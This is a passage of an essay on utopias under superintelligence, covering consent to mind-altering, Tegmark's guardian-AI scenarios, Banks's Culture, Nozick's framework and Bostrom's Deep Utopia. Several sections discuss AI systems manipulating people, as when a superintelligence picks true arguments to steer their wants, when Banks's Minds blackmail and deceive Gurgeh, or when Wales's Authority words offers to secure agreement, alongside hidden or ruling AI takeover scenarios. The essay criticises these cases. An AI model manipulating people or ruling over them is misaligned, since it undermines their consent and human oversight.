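The most obvious test of whether it is acceptable to change someone's mind is prior consent. Mond's conditioning of embryos fails it. Unless parents may consent for their children, so do all schooling and Pearce's plan for parents to choose their children's usual level of happiness. Adults can consent for themselves, but nobody can know beforehand what a greatly altered mind is like. Pearce compares us to a five-year-old who has been told the facts about sex. Even genuine consent can be troubling. A woman who cannot afford to leave a cruel husband might ask for a treatment that will stop her wanting to. She understands the treatment, and it would make her happier, but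 her consent is an adaptation to having no way out. A helper who could offer her a flat should do that first.

Changing in small steps, Yudkowsky's answer to Williams, doesn't limit how far a person eventually changes. If someone loses 1% of her remaining original concerns each year, about 5% of them are left after 300 years. She could be growing wiser, or an AI could be slowly turning her into someone content to stare at a wall. Some sudden changes are also welcome, and a man whose depression lifts overnight has no reason to wish it had taken ten years.

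A reversible change seems safer. *My $0.02* proposes a temporary change with a forced return, after which the original mind, with its memories as intact as possible, decides whether to make the change permanent. This would catch many mistakes, though after a week of extraordinary pleasure anyone might be unable to refuse a second. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a case from the Netherlands of a 62-year-old man who had an electrode in his brain for severe Parkinson's disease. With the current on, he could move but was manic and ran up serious debts. With it off, he was lucid but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The change could be undone at any time and he had approved it while lucid, but it is hard to say he chose the manic mind, because what he wanted was to move.

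The last mark of a legitimate change is that the person can still say why she wants what she wants, and would give it up if the reasons turned out to be bad. Mond's citizens fail this test because they repeat slogans they heard in their sleep. Mond retorts that everybody believes things because of conditioning, but that is a good reason to ask whether a belief can survive criticism, however it began. This mark is the most promising of the four because it keeps the person able to notice that something has gone wrong. But a superintelligence that wanted you to be content with very little could use only true statements and valid arguments, picking from the thousands it knows the ones that would move you in that direction. You could defend every step of your reasoning even though the superintelligence had chosen the conclusion.

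The problem there is the selection, and the test that caught the AI with the million-dollar target works here too. Would it have let you go on wanting more if you had found better arguments for doing so? An honest teacher would have, even if she was disappointed.

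## The case for living under a benevolent superintelligence

Defenders of a guardian AI assume that it wants people to live well, and argue that it would govern better than any human ever has. A superintelligence that steers people with carefully chosen truths would be dangerous if it wanted them to settle for very little.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), his book about advanced AI. In four of them, a superintelligence protects people, rules them or just keeps them. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, sums up each one in a sentence or two.

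In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, a superintelligence runs society openly and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life and lets people move between them. The protector god knows and can do almost anything, but it hides. It intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their destiny, so many doubt that it exists. The gatekeeper stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible. People have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technology can never advance past that point. The zookeeper keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

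| Scenario | Do people know? | May they refuse? | What does the AI aim at? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | No, though most approve | A good life for people, under its rules |
| Protector god | Many doubt it exists | No, since they can't refuse help they don't know about | Human happiness, including a feeling of control |
| Gatekeeper | They would notice the limit on technology | Only in matters unrelated to superintelligence | Preventing a rival |
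| Zookeeper | Yes | No | Its own purposes |

The dictator and the zookeeper both rule openly, and nobody can refuse either of them. They differ in their goals, so if the dictator's goal turned out to be slightly wrong, its subjects could end up in the zoo with no way out. The gatekeeper takes much less from people, but it leaves them with war and disease, and its ban would stop them from ever becoming superintelligent themselves.

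### Why people might want a guardian

The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, most of them from preventable causes. Wars continue, and some parents beat their children without the police ever finding out. A superintelligence could cure the diseases, disarm the armies and detect the beatings. Anyone who would reject it to preserve human independence has to explain why independence is worth so many lives.

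Tegmark uses game theory, the mathematics of strategy, to explain why people may gain by giving up power. Cooperation that benefits a whole group can still collapse if each member does better by cheating, so members often accept a higher authority that punishes cheating. Citizens accept a police force, and the immune system plays a similar role in the body by killing cancerous cells. Countries have no such authority above them. Two rival countries might both be safest if neither built a new weapon, yet both build it because each fears being the only one without it. A superintelligent guardian that was certain to stop them both would remove that fear.

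Human rulers have families to enrich and supporters to pay, and many fear what will happen to them when they lose office. Under a Goodreads review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader argued that a superintelligence would have no ego and no family or nation to favour. Another replied that defenders of such a ruler should at least call it a benevolent dictator.

But an incorruptible ruler can still have a bad goal. The genie in Yudkowsky's story takes no bribes and favours nobody, but it separates Stephen from his wife and daughter. Such a ruler could also be harder to escape than a human one, because citizens can sometimes bribe a corrupt official to ignore a terrible law, and every human tyrant eventually dies. The guardian's makers might have written its goal to favour themselves.

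Tegmark also notes that a government has to give its citizens enough in return for their obedience, or they may overthrow it. A superintelligence with robots wouldn't need taxes, soldiers or obedience, so it would treat people well only as long as its goal required it.

Defenders can answer that most people have little control to lose. One voter has almost no influence over wars or interest rates, and her employer decides how she spends most of her waking hours. Under a guardian she would lose her tiny share in running the country but might gain a great deal of freedom in running her own life. This is a good argument, and the control that matters most in fun theory is control over one's own life. But voters together can remove a bad government, and without that power her new freedom would depend entirely on the guardian's goodwill.

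### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the fullest fictional defence of guardianship. His Culture is a civilization about eleven thousand years old that has no money because it can make more than anyone asks for. Its citizens choose how they look, release drugs from glands in their own brains, and live in perfect health for around four hundred years, after which most choose to die. Superintelligences called Minds run the ships and the huge artificial worlds where people live.

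The Culture avoids some of the dangers of Tegmark's dictator. It has many Minds, which can act together against one that turns bad. Its citizens can refuse almost anything and can leave, as one faction did when the Culture went to war. Banks also made a critic of the Culture the hero of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, who fights against it because he thinks it would take the meaning out of life.

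People who run AI companies admire these books. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among Banks's fans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning life after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". Boucher and McAvan object that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and that this suits a technological elite sure of its own good intentions.

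Some readers go further and think the Culture is a dystopia in disguise. Its trillions of citizens come from several humanoid species, yet nearly all share the same values. It seems to have no sociopaths of its own, and has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Anybody could raise an army of clones, but almost everyone has only enough children to replace themselves. These readers suspect that the Minds shape the population through propaganda or genetic design, which would make the Culture a gentler *Brave New World*.

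Its defenders reply that sociopathy harms nearly everyone it touches, so breeding it out would be a kindness, and that no society can survive if it lets some members raise armies to exterminate the rest. They also doubt that humans could run things better. One compares the Minds to a chess program, which you would let choose your moves if your life depended on beating Garry Kasparov.

*The Player of Games* is better evidence for the darker reading because the manipulation happens in the plot. Gurgeh, a bored master of board games, cheats in a match at the urging of a drone (an intelligent robot), which then blackmails him into a mission to the cruel Empire of Azad. The empire chooses its ruler through an enormous game. Gurgeh plays it well, the empire collapses, and he finds out that the Minds had planned this. On the last page, the reader learns that the drone was working for them.

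The Minds had a good cause, and Gurgeh had the best year of his life. They could have told him the truth and asked for his help, but he might have refused. A guardian that understands people well enough to predict their refusals will often find it easier to arrange their agreement than to ask for it. Making the guardian kinder doesn't remove this temptation, because the more it cares about the result, the more certain it will be that the result justifies arranging their agreement.

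### Taking away the leading role

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) argues that the Culture would have a serious problem even if the Minds never manipulated anybody. He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Yudkowsky complains that the story "has an extra lion", because Aslan gathers the army, leads it and defeats the witch, and could have done it all without the children.

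Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine the same wealth, health, freedom and long life in a world without Minds to take over as the main characters. If they would prefer that world, the Minds are a drawback. An imagined opponent objects that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without the Minds. Yudkowsky replies that this makes them a necessary evil.

Yudkowsky objects to having greater minds close by, working on the same problems as people. Their existence elsewhere doesn't bother him, since he thinks the universe is big enough to contain many of them already. The Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". The Culture tries to give its citizens a purpose by sending them to help less advanced civilizations, but a Mind could do that work better and faster. He also asks what would happen when there was nobody left to rescue, and thinks a life should be worth living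 without good works to justify it.

His first remedy is to keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field. People would grow more intelligent at a pace they enjoyed, perhaps until they became Minds themselves, and would decide together what kind of galaxy to make. Any superintelligence built before then should, if possible, have no consciousness, so that it would be a powerful process and not a new person. He also thinks no programmer has the right to hand over humanity's role on everyone else's behalf.

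One reader objected that under this plan, somebody among billions of people will want to grow as fast as possible and will soon overshadow the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that a single authority could keep the fastest growers apart or slow their experience of time, so that a century for others felt like a year to them. Another reader answered that people living at different speeds couldn't share a society. The plan also needs something strong enough to restrain a budding Mind, which looks a lot like Tegmark's gatekeeper. So this remedy still requires a guardian, but gives it a much smaller job.

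His other remedy is to create new human-level people with a different emotional makeup, so that they don't feel overshadowed. Doing this to people already alive would solve the problem by removing their objection to being overshadowed, as Huxley's Controllers do with the Epsilons.

### Readers who don't mind

Many of Yudkowsky's readers did not share his preference. One said he would welcome superintelligences for the sake of diversity, and that he was never going to be the main character anyway. The same is true of most people. Someone who has never expected to change history loses nothing when a Mind changes it instead, and she can still be the main character in her family or village.

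Another reader thought humans needed the Minds for protection, because some people will always want to seize power and will wreck any society that can't stop them. A third mentioned Ziller, the composer in Banks's *Look to Windward*, who asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. It could, but it tells him that this doesn't diminish his work. People also still play chess against each other, decades after computers began to beat them. People keep doing some activities after machines surpass them, though the examples don't cover work that people do because somebody needs the result.

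Religion is a harder case for Yudkowsky. One reader pointed out that most of humanity believes in omnipotent beings who look after its welfare, and few believers complain that God has stolen their role. Yudkowsky thinks Christianity has the same flaw as Narnia, but many of the believers who live with this supposed flaw say their faith gives their lives meaning. A defender of his view could reply that believers usually think God leaves the important choices to them. If so, people may readily accept a superior being and object only when it does everything itself.

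The economist Robin Hanson doubted there was much point in reading one man's wish list, since Yudkowsky's intuitions seemed so far from other people's. Yudkowsky answered that when people disagree about what is worth wanting for its own sake, all anyone can do is describe a picture that brings out the preference. That is a fair account of how such arguments work, but it also means that *Amputation of Destiny* gives people who feel nothing when they look at his picture little reason to change their minds.

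### Is it enough to feel in control?

The protector god is meant to satisfy both sides, because people would have a guardian and still feel like the main characters. Psychologists have some evidence that the feeling matters by itself. In 1969 David Glass, Jerome Singer and Lucy Friedman exposed volunteers to bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. Some had a button that would stop it but were asked not to use it unless they had to, and hardly anyone did. The volunteers with a button later worked longer on insoluble puzzles and missed fewer mistakes when proofreading than people who had heard the same noise without one. A disconnected button would presumably have helped them just as much.

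How much control people would lose depends on what the hidden AI does. One protector god might deflect asteroids and leave everything else alone, so people would have nearly all the control they thought they had. Another might choose the winner of every election and make voters believe they had decided it. Both fit Conn's description, but only the first lets people's choices change what happens, which is also why stable rules are better than a managed life.

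A protector god must let some children die whom it could have saved, because curing every disease overnight would reveal that it exists. A dictator AI that ruled openly could save them all. The protector god therefore gives up much of the best argument for having a guardian in order to preserve people's feeling that they control their own lives.

Even someone who thinks that only feelings matter has a reason to want real control rather than the illusion of it. If the guardian makes a mistake, people with real control can notice and stop it, but people who only feel in control will blame themselves or bad luck, and the mistake will continue. The feeling of control would be enough only if the guardian never made a serious mistake, and people couldn't check that without seeing what it was doing.

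### What people are willing to hand over

Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) covers the first 14,866 responses to a Future of Life Institute survey linked to his book. The survey asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and which of his twelve future scenarios they preferred. Respondents chose to take part and were probably much more interested in AI than most people. The names of the scenarios also sway their choices, since "Libertarian Utopia" sounds far nicer than "Zookeeper". So the survey can't show how many people would accept a guardian.

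Experiments can at least show what people give up when they have to choose. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 people to imagine investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each adviser offered a return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or took the money without asking. People rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average rating was 2.4 points higher when the algorithm offered the better return, but only 0.5 points higher when it gave them the final say. In a second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest. The return again had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect of control.

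The third experiment was about dating. An adviser picked a partner for each of 210 people with either 75% or 95% accuracy, and here the final say mattered more. It moved the average by 1.7 points, while the extra accuracy moved it by 1.3. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.)

People therefore seem happy to hand over decisions when they know exactly what they want, such as more money, and more reluctant when the decision is about whom to love. A guardian would affect both kinds of decision. The experiments can't show how much control is worth in general, because the researchers chose the size of the benefits. A return seven times as large is hard to refuse, and a smaller one might have made control look more important. Each participant also knowingly gave up a single decision and could choose differently next time, which nobody could do with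 a superintelligence in charge of the world.

Support for AI in government varies widely with the poll question. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of 2,500 Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) found that 41% of 1,496 likely American voters under 40 supported letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49% opposed it. But according to the published questions, respondents were first told that many Americans were unhappy with their officials. The sponsor, the Heartland Institute, was also campaigning against the idea and called the results "stunning".

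Americans are warier when the decision is about a particular person. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, though 72% had used a major AI tool. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of 1,099 American adults trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones.

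Some of the support for AI rule comes from distrust of politicians. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, from the same project, found that people trusted the chatbots without trusting the companies that make them, and a ruling AI would have makers too. Support can also shrink when people vote. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, a candidate promised to run the city with AI. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), support fell from one election to the next, and the "AI mayor" received only 516 votes in 2022.

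In the project's ninth round, which comes closest to asking about a guardian, 36.6% of 1,103 people in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions, while 49.7% wanted one to help them understand the issues and leave the decisions to them. Even when the question assumed that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Two thirds of the participants were under 35 and all had internet access, so the sample doesn't represent the world's population. The answers may also reflect doubts about today's AI that people couldn't put aside when asked to imagine a better one.

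In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed with the explanation that "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not. Defenders of an AI guardian cite the same fact in its favour, because a ruler with nothing to gain has no reason to cheat, but such a ruler also loses nothing when it makes mistakes.

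## The case for letting people choose among many worlds

Pluralists think people differ too much for any one paradise to suit them all, so a designer should build a framework that can hold many worlds and let people choose among them. In their view, Yudkowsky, Pearce and the fool who raised the genie ask the wrong question, because each starts with a picture of the good life and asks how to give it to everyone.

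In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine thought experiment, argued for letting people choose among many worlds. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Buddha, Henry Ford, you and your parents, and asks which society would be best for all of them. Would it be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, safe or dangerous? Would people marry? He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be right for everybody, and even more incredible that anyone already knows what it is.

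### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick begins by supposing that you can create any world, including its people, by imagining it. Those people have the same power, so they can stay or leave for worlds they imagine, whose inhabitants can leave too. He calls a world that all its people may leave an association, and one that some of them may not leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live.

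Exploiters do badly under these rules. Suppose nine farmers each harvest ten baskets of grain, and a tenth man rules them and takes four from each. The farmers can imagine the same world without him, move there and keep everything. But if he designs an irrigation system that raises each harvest to thirteen, his presence adds 27 baskets, and they will let him take up to that many. Other worlds that would gain as much can outbid any lower offer, so his share should rise to about 27. Nozick expects people in a stable association to receive what their presence adds, unless everybody there accepts another rule, such as equal shares. Someone who can add very little would depend on gifts or on neighbours who believe in sharing. Nozick offers this as an intuitive argument and doesn't prove that stable associations exist.

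Nozick's thought experiment has a loophole that matters a great deal if the creator is an AI. You could create people whose greatest wish is to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids creating people in a way that you know will make them want to stay, whether you give them that desire directly or by choosing their past. The rule covers only what the creator knows, because nobody can exploit an effect he doesn't foresee. A superintelligence would foresee nearly all the effects of its choices, so under a strict reading it could create almost nobody. A workable rule would have to depend on why the AI made people as they are.

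In reality, people cannot create the neighbours they want, moving is expensive, and communities can attack each other or hide the alternatives from their members. Nozick's nearest equivalent is a wide range of communities under a minimal state that protects people from force. People may join any community whose members accept them, and leave when they like. "Utopia will consist of utopias," he writes. Communities can have strict rules because people agreed to live there. A commune can refuse to let a member keep her own earnings, and a village can ban books that no government may ban.

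Nozick also argues that even if one society is best for everyone, somebody still has to find out what it is. He asks readers to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. He would rather let many groups try their ideas, while people abandon the communities that fail and copy the ones that work. This argument is weaker when the designer is a superintelligence, which would know far more than cavemen or us. His main argument holds up better, because if people really want different lives, knowing more about them won't reveal one world that suits them all.

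### A free ticket out

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). The usual liberal rule is that people may do what they like if they don't harm anyone else, but our neighbours can affect what we do even when they follow it. When Alexander was on a diet, his colleagues left open boxes of free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always took at least one. So it is reasonable to want neighbours who share our standards, but if everyone pursued this through the law, each faction would try to ban what the others love.

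He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group big enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists, radical capitalists and dieters each settle under their own rules. A common government called UniGov stops colonies from invading or polluting each other, and keeps out broadcasts that a colony doesn't want. Its most important job is to protect the right to leave. If a girl in the Christian colony turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, UniGov gives her a free ticket to somewhere that suits her. If anyone tries to stop her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

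Alexander himself doubts that many people would move. He notes that Americans can already choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are.

This is a problem for Nozick too. According to the philosopher Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia*, a community that nobody leaves is a utopia in Nozick's sense only if its members stay because they can't think of anywhere better. They may be staying because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose a woman rates her life at 40 and expects 70 in another colony, minus 35 for losing her family if she moves. She stays, and to an outsider she looks satisfied. A superintelligence could give her a house, a job and the new colony's language, but it couldn't make her parents forgive her for leaving.

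Bader also describes a case in which one person's freedom to leave harms everyone else. Suppose a community will collapse without its only doctor, who wants to live elsewhere. An AI that tried to get as many people as possible into their favourite worlds would make her stay, because her leaving would cause hundreds of others to lose theirs. The right to leave therefore has to protect each person separately, even when overriding it would put more people in the worlds they prefer.

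Children are a harder problem still, because they never chose their colony. Alexander would have UniGov enforce strict laws on child-rearing and require every child to take a class about the other colonies. A UniGov representative would teach the class and give directions to the nearest office that hands out tickets to leave. Parents who founded a colony to escape the secular world will see the class as the kind of influence they were escaping. Someone also has to decide what counts as an unbiased account of the other colonies.

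The class is still worth imposing. Bader points out that Nozick's argument for the framework depends only on whether people are now where they want to be. By that test, a community could brainwash its unhappy members, or even kill them, and still count as a utopia, though Nozick's separate theory of rights forbids the killing. Without some protection for how children form their wants, a right to leave would mean little to people who grew up unable to want to leave.

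### Four doors and a way back

The citizens in Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, begin in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a self-contained world:

- Door 1 leads to today's world without things like disease, hunger, violence, racism and sexism.
- Door 2 leads to constant pleasure or enlightenment, without boredom.
- Door 3 leads to a world where everyone has health and comfort and can make art, games or science, but people still compete, envy each other and fail. One "song" there takes about fifty years, because the listener lives through a whole marriage and divorce before hearing it in a bar.
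- Door 4 leads to a similar world in which meditation and related practices have made nearly everyone calmer and kinder.

Anyone may add a world, including one with its own waiting room. Karnofsky finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the four worlds. The readers he surveyed rated single improvements, such as an end to hunger, above any complete utopia.

People in the waiting room also choose how they will reconsider. They can remember the room and return at any time by silently reciting a pass code, or forget it and find themselves back there every ten years, free to resume their life or pick another door. Lives last roughly 500 years, long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, so someone who chose to forget would reconsider about fifty times.

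The choice of plan matters most behind Door 2. Someone in constant pleasure has no reason to recite a pass code, so her right to leave at any time does her almost no good. The ten-year plan takes her out whether or not she wants to leave. Whether this helps depends on whether she returns with her old mind or one accustomed to bliss, and Karnofsky doesn't say which.

Behind the other doors, the pass code has a drawback. A woman going through a painful divorce would know that she could leave that night, much like Yudkowsky's player with a button that wins the level. Forgetting removes the temptation but leaves her with no way out. If she is miserable in her second year, she has eight more to go. Karnofsky says in a footnote that people who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who don't, so a friend who told her the truth would probably fail.

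Nozick counts keeping people ignorant of other communities as a threat to their freedom. If someone asked to forget them, her consent is a good defence for a short stay in a fairly safe world, but a poor one for a long stay in a cruel world that somebody else added to the list. A designer could let people set conditions before they forget, such as "bring me back if I ever want to die".

Karnofsky's scheme doesn't cover children, since every citizen starts in the waiting room. People behind Door 3 still raise families, and a child born there has not agreed to forget anything. Telling her about the doors might reveal the secret to parents who had chosen not to know. Her mother's ten years might run out when the child is six, and her mother could decide not to go back. The designer could bring every child to the waiting room at eighteen, but that wouldn't help a child whose mother leaves before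 then.

### The end of the world in *Worth the Candle*

Alexander Wales's web novel *Worth the Candle* ends with a being called the Authority, which gains unlimited power and replaces the old world within minutes. It cures the sick, feeds the hungry and sends everyone an avatar, a small part of itself in the form of a person, to explain what has happened. It values happiness, freedom and informed consent, so it generally changes people only if they understand and agree. It never lies, and it reads minds only with permission.

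People then choose among graded heavens. In the high ones, they can have nearly anything they ask for and can transform their own minds. In the middle ones, work keeps some of its value. In the low ones, people have to work, and in the lowest they can be injured or die. But anyone may withdraw consent to pain, and the Authority then moves them elsewhere.

Some people are unhappy about this. A farmer hears that his crop, his land and his tractor are worthless, and feels his life's work was wasted. The Authority keeps the old world running for those who prefer it, but replaces those who leave with actors, which aren't people and will admit it if asked. A university teacher learns that actors would already make up 40% of his class, and probably 80% by the end of the conversation. Another man finds the actors so repellent that he gives up the old world for a low heaven, where his neighbours will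 be real people.

That man could stay, but he still lost the world he wanted, because it consisted largely of other people, who were free to leave. A right to leave doesn't protect people who want things to stay as they were. Pluralists can fairly reply that nobody is entitled to a world that depends on keeping others in it against their will.

The teacher sees the weak point in the Authority's idea of consent, which is that it can arrange people's agreement instead of simply asking for it, as the Minds did when they sent Gurgeh to Azad. When the avatar first offers to heal his bad leg, he refuses, as it expected. When it offers again later, he remarks that it is asking because it thinks he will say yes. It agrees, and he says yes. It also tells him that it chose the words "high" and "low" to try to make the high heavens more attractive.

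The Authority spoils consent when it picks the timing, the wording and the avatar's appearance to get a particular answer. Predicting the answer doesn't spoil consent by itself. A friend who offers you coffee because she knows you want some hasn't manipulated you, and the Authority did leave the leg alone while the teacher was refusing. A more careful designer could ask everyone the same questions in the same words, and ask again some weeks later before doing anything irreversible.

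Nobody consents to the Authority itself, however. One reader objected that when the Authority talks about consent, it means that it will keep its power and people will agree to how it uses that power. It also requires anyone who wants a child to ask permission, because nobody can consent to being born. That reason would rule out every birth, yet the Authority allows those it expects to be good for both the child and the parents. So it relies on its own judgment of what makes a good life, which pluralists hoped to avoid.

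### Who keeps the doors open?

All these schemes need a power strong enough to enforce them. Nozick has a minimal state, Alexander has UniGov's army, Wales has the Authority, and Karnofsky doesn't say who runs the waiting room. In a world with superintelligence, the enforcer would presumably be a guardian AI. It would decide much less than a benevolent dictator, so it would have fewer ways to go wrong. But if it did go wrong, nobody could escape, because it would control every world they could move to.

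People also can't refuse the framework. Nozick calls utopians who would force everyone into one kind of community "imperialistic." His framework would let them have their own community but not conquer anyone else's. Bader agrees that the framework imposes an ideal on them, but defends it because everyone's wishes about their own community could, in principle, all come true together, whereas two people who each want the whole world to follow their own religion can't both succeed.

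This defence treats very different wishes about other people's communities alike. Someone who objects to another colony beating its children has such a wish, and so does someone who objects to farms where animals live in pain. The right to leave doesn't address these objections, because a small child or a pig can't ask to leave. Pluralists therefore need some rules that apply to every world, as Alexander accepts for children. Each further rule makes the worlds more alike and gives the enforcer more to judge.

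Karnofsky would prefer not to build such a framework all at once, because he thinks real progress comes from many small decisions, with different people making different choices and seeing how they turn out. If a treatment made people much calmer, for example, many would take it, but others might decline because they thought it made life less interesting. Gradual change avoids giving one enforcer all the power in a single step and leaves more chances to correct mistakes. But in the meantime, people in places that won't let them leave would have no UniGov to help them get out.

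## Bostrom on purpose when machines do everything better

People behind any of Karnofsky's four doors would still have to fill their days, even if whatever runs the waiting room could do almost everything better. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem. His earlier book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, but here he supposes that everything goes well. In his solved world, no practical task needs human effort, and people can also reshape their own minds, including their moods and talents.

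### From no jobs to no chores

Bostrom thinks the loss of paid work is the smaller problem. According to Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls it "shallow redundancy" and proposes a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. People who lose their jobs today often become unhappy, but they usually lose income and standing as well.

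A solved world doesn't satisfy every desire. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom mentions two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. They can't both have it, however rich the world becomes. But neither could get a longer yacht by working harder, because nobody would pay for work that an AI does better and more cheaply.

"Deep redundancy" extends to leisure, because people do much of what they call leisure to get a result. Someone might spend a day off going to the gym, studying Italian and shopping for a lamp. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit Italian into her brain and would know which lamp she would like. Bostrom compares the practical need to do things to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. He wonders whether people without that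 need would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains why Bostrom doubts that even raising children, which seems a safer source of purpose than shopping, would remain one. If an AI nanny were more responsive than any parent, and even had the kinds of flaws that help a child grow, a father who insisted on doing the job himself would harm his daughter a little every day in order to have something to do. This assumes that she gains nothing from his being her father, which many people would dispute. Even if they are right, parenting couldn't fill a very long life, as the writer Calum Chace notes in his account of the book. Twenty years of it take up a quarter of an eighty-year life but only 2% of a thousand-year one.

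A rough test of whether an activity is still worth doing yourself is whether you care who produces the result or how. If you don't, a machine can supply the result and you have no reason to do the work.

| Activity | What a machine could do instead | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising for health | Condition the body overnight | Nothing |
| Studying to know Italian | Edit the language into the brain | Nothing |
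| Playing golf | Put the ball in all 18 holes | The game, because the rules require a club |
| Making a gift by hand | Make a finer one | Your own work, which the gift was meant to express |
| Apologising | Write a better apology | Your being sorry |

Whether an activity still has a purpose depends on what the person wants from it. Someone who runs for her health could stop, but someone who wants to finish a marathon herself would still have to train.

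### What Bostrom thinks would be left

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. The innermost is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He thinks they might change their minds if they could sample what would be available, and suggests it could turn out to be the most important good. He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that the pleasure comes with rich mental content. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, with far sharper minds than ours.

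These people are still only spectators, so Bostrom adds activities worth doing for their own sake. Artificial purpose gives these activities a goal. A golfer sets herself an arbitrary goal that limits how she may reach it, so picking up the ball and dropping it in the hole wouldn't count. People in a solved world could likewise add "without asking the AI" to any goal.

The outermost ring is social and cultural entanglement, where other people's wishes and traditions require your own effort. A friend may want something made by you, or a religion may require you to fast. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which a robot can't do for them.

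Bostrom also separates several goods that people tend to lump together as "a meaningful life", because a solved world would affect them differently.

Interestingness is the value that might run out. A reader may exhaust Shakespeare after some decades, but Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. He also suspects that nothing in his lectures can interest his students as much as a toy xylophone did when they turned one. A mind that had stopped growing could still have a life like a kaleidoscope, with endless new patterns made by the same rules, though Yudkowsky would object that it would learn nothing from them.

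Fulfilment roughly means developing and using one's abilities, and a solved world might provide it, since an AI could design challenges that fully stretch improved minds. Purpose is more at risk. Bostrom describes it as a worthwhile aim that takes sustained effort and draws on a person's various capacities, and almost every such aim would have a shortcut that made the effort unnecessary.

Whether life can be meaningful when machines do everything better depends on which theory of meaning is right. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, which people whose efforts are redundant couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good. His own theory ties meaning to a purpose that encompasses a person's life and comes from beyond everyday concerns, and Hammerton explains that a life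 with such a purpose need not produce anything.

### What altruists would do

Yudkowsky (2009) considered a version of this problem fifteen years earlier in *Higher Purpose*, where he complains about the advice that unhappy people should choose a good cause to suit their personality, as they would choose curtains. He accepts that having a purpose makes people happier, and presumes that a useless or harmful one works just as well if they believe in it. But he argues that someone who takes up a cause to feel better is still thinking about herself. In his view, a real purpose begins when she notices, for example, that a hundred thousand people die of old age every day and sets out to stop it.

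Bostrom wants a superintelligence to fix every problem where fixing it immediately matters more than having people fix it. That would leave altruists with nobody to rescue. He wouldn't keep victims around to give altruists something to do, but he also counts altruism among the human qualities worth saving. He answers that people would still care about friends, family, truth, art and freedom. They would lose only problems so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them.

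It is easier for altruists to be useful in Yudkowsky's future than in Bostrom's because Yudkowsky's superintelligence leaves lesser problems for people to solve. If a friend's play has a weak last act, it stays weak until a person improves it. In Bostrom's world, anyone could ask a machine to improve it, so a person who wants to help has to choose not to ask. One of Yudkowsky's readers said she would be happy to sing something simple and please one listener. She could do that in Yudkowsky's world, but in Bostrom's only if the listener would rather hear her than a machine that sings better.

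### Adopting a purpose in order to have one

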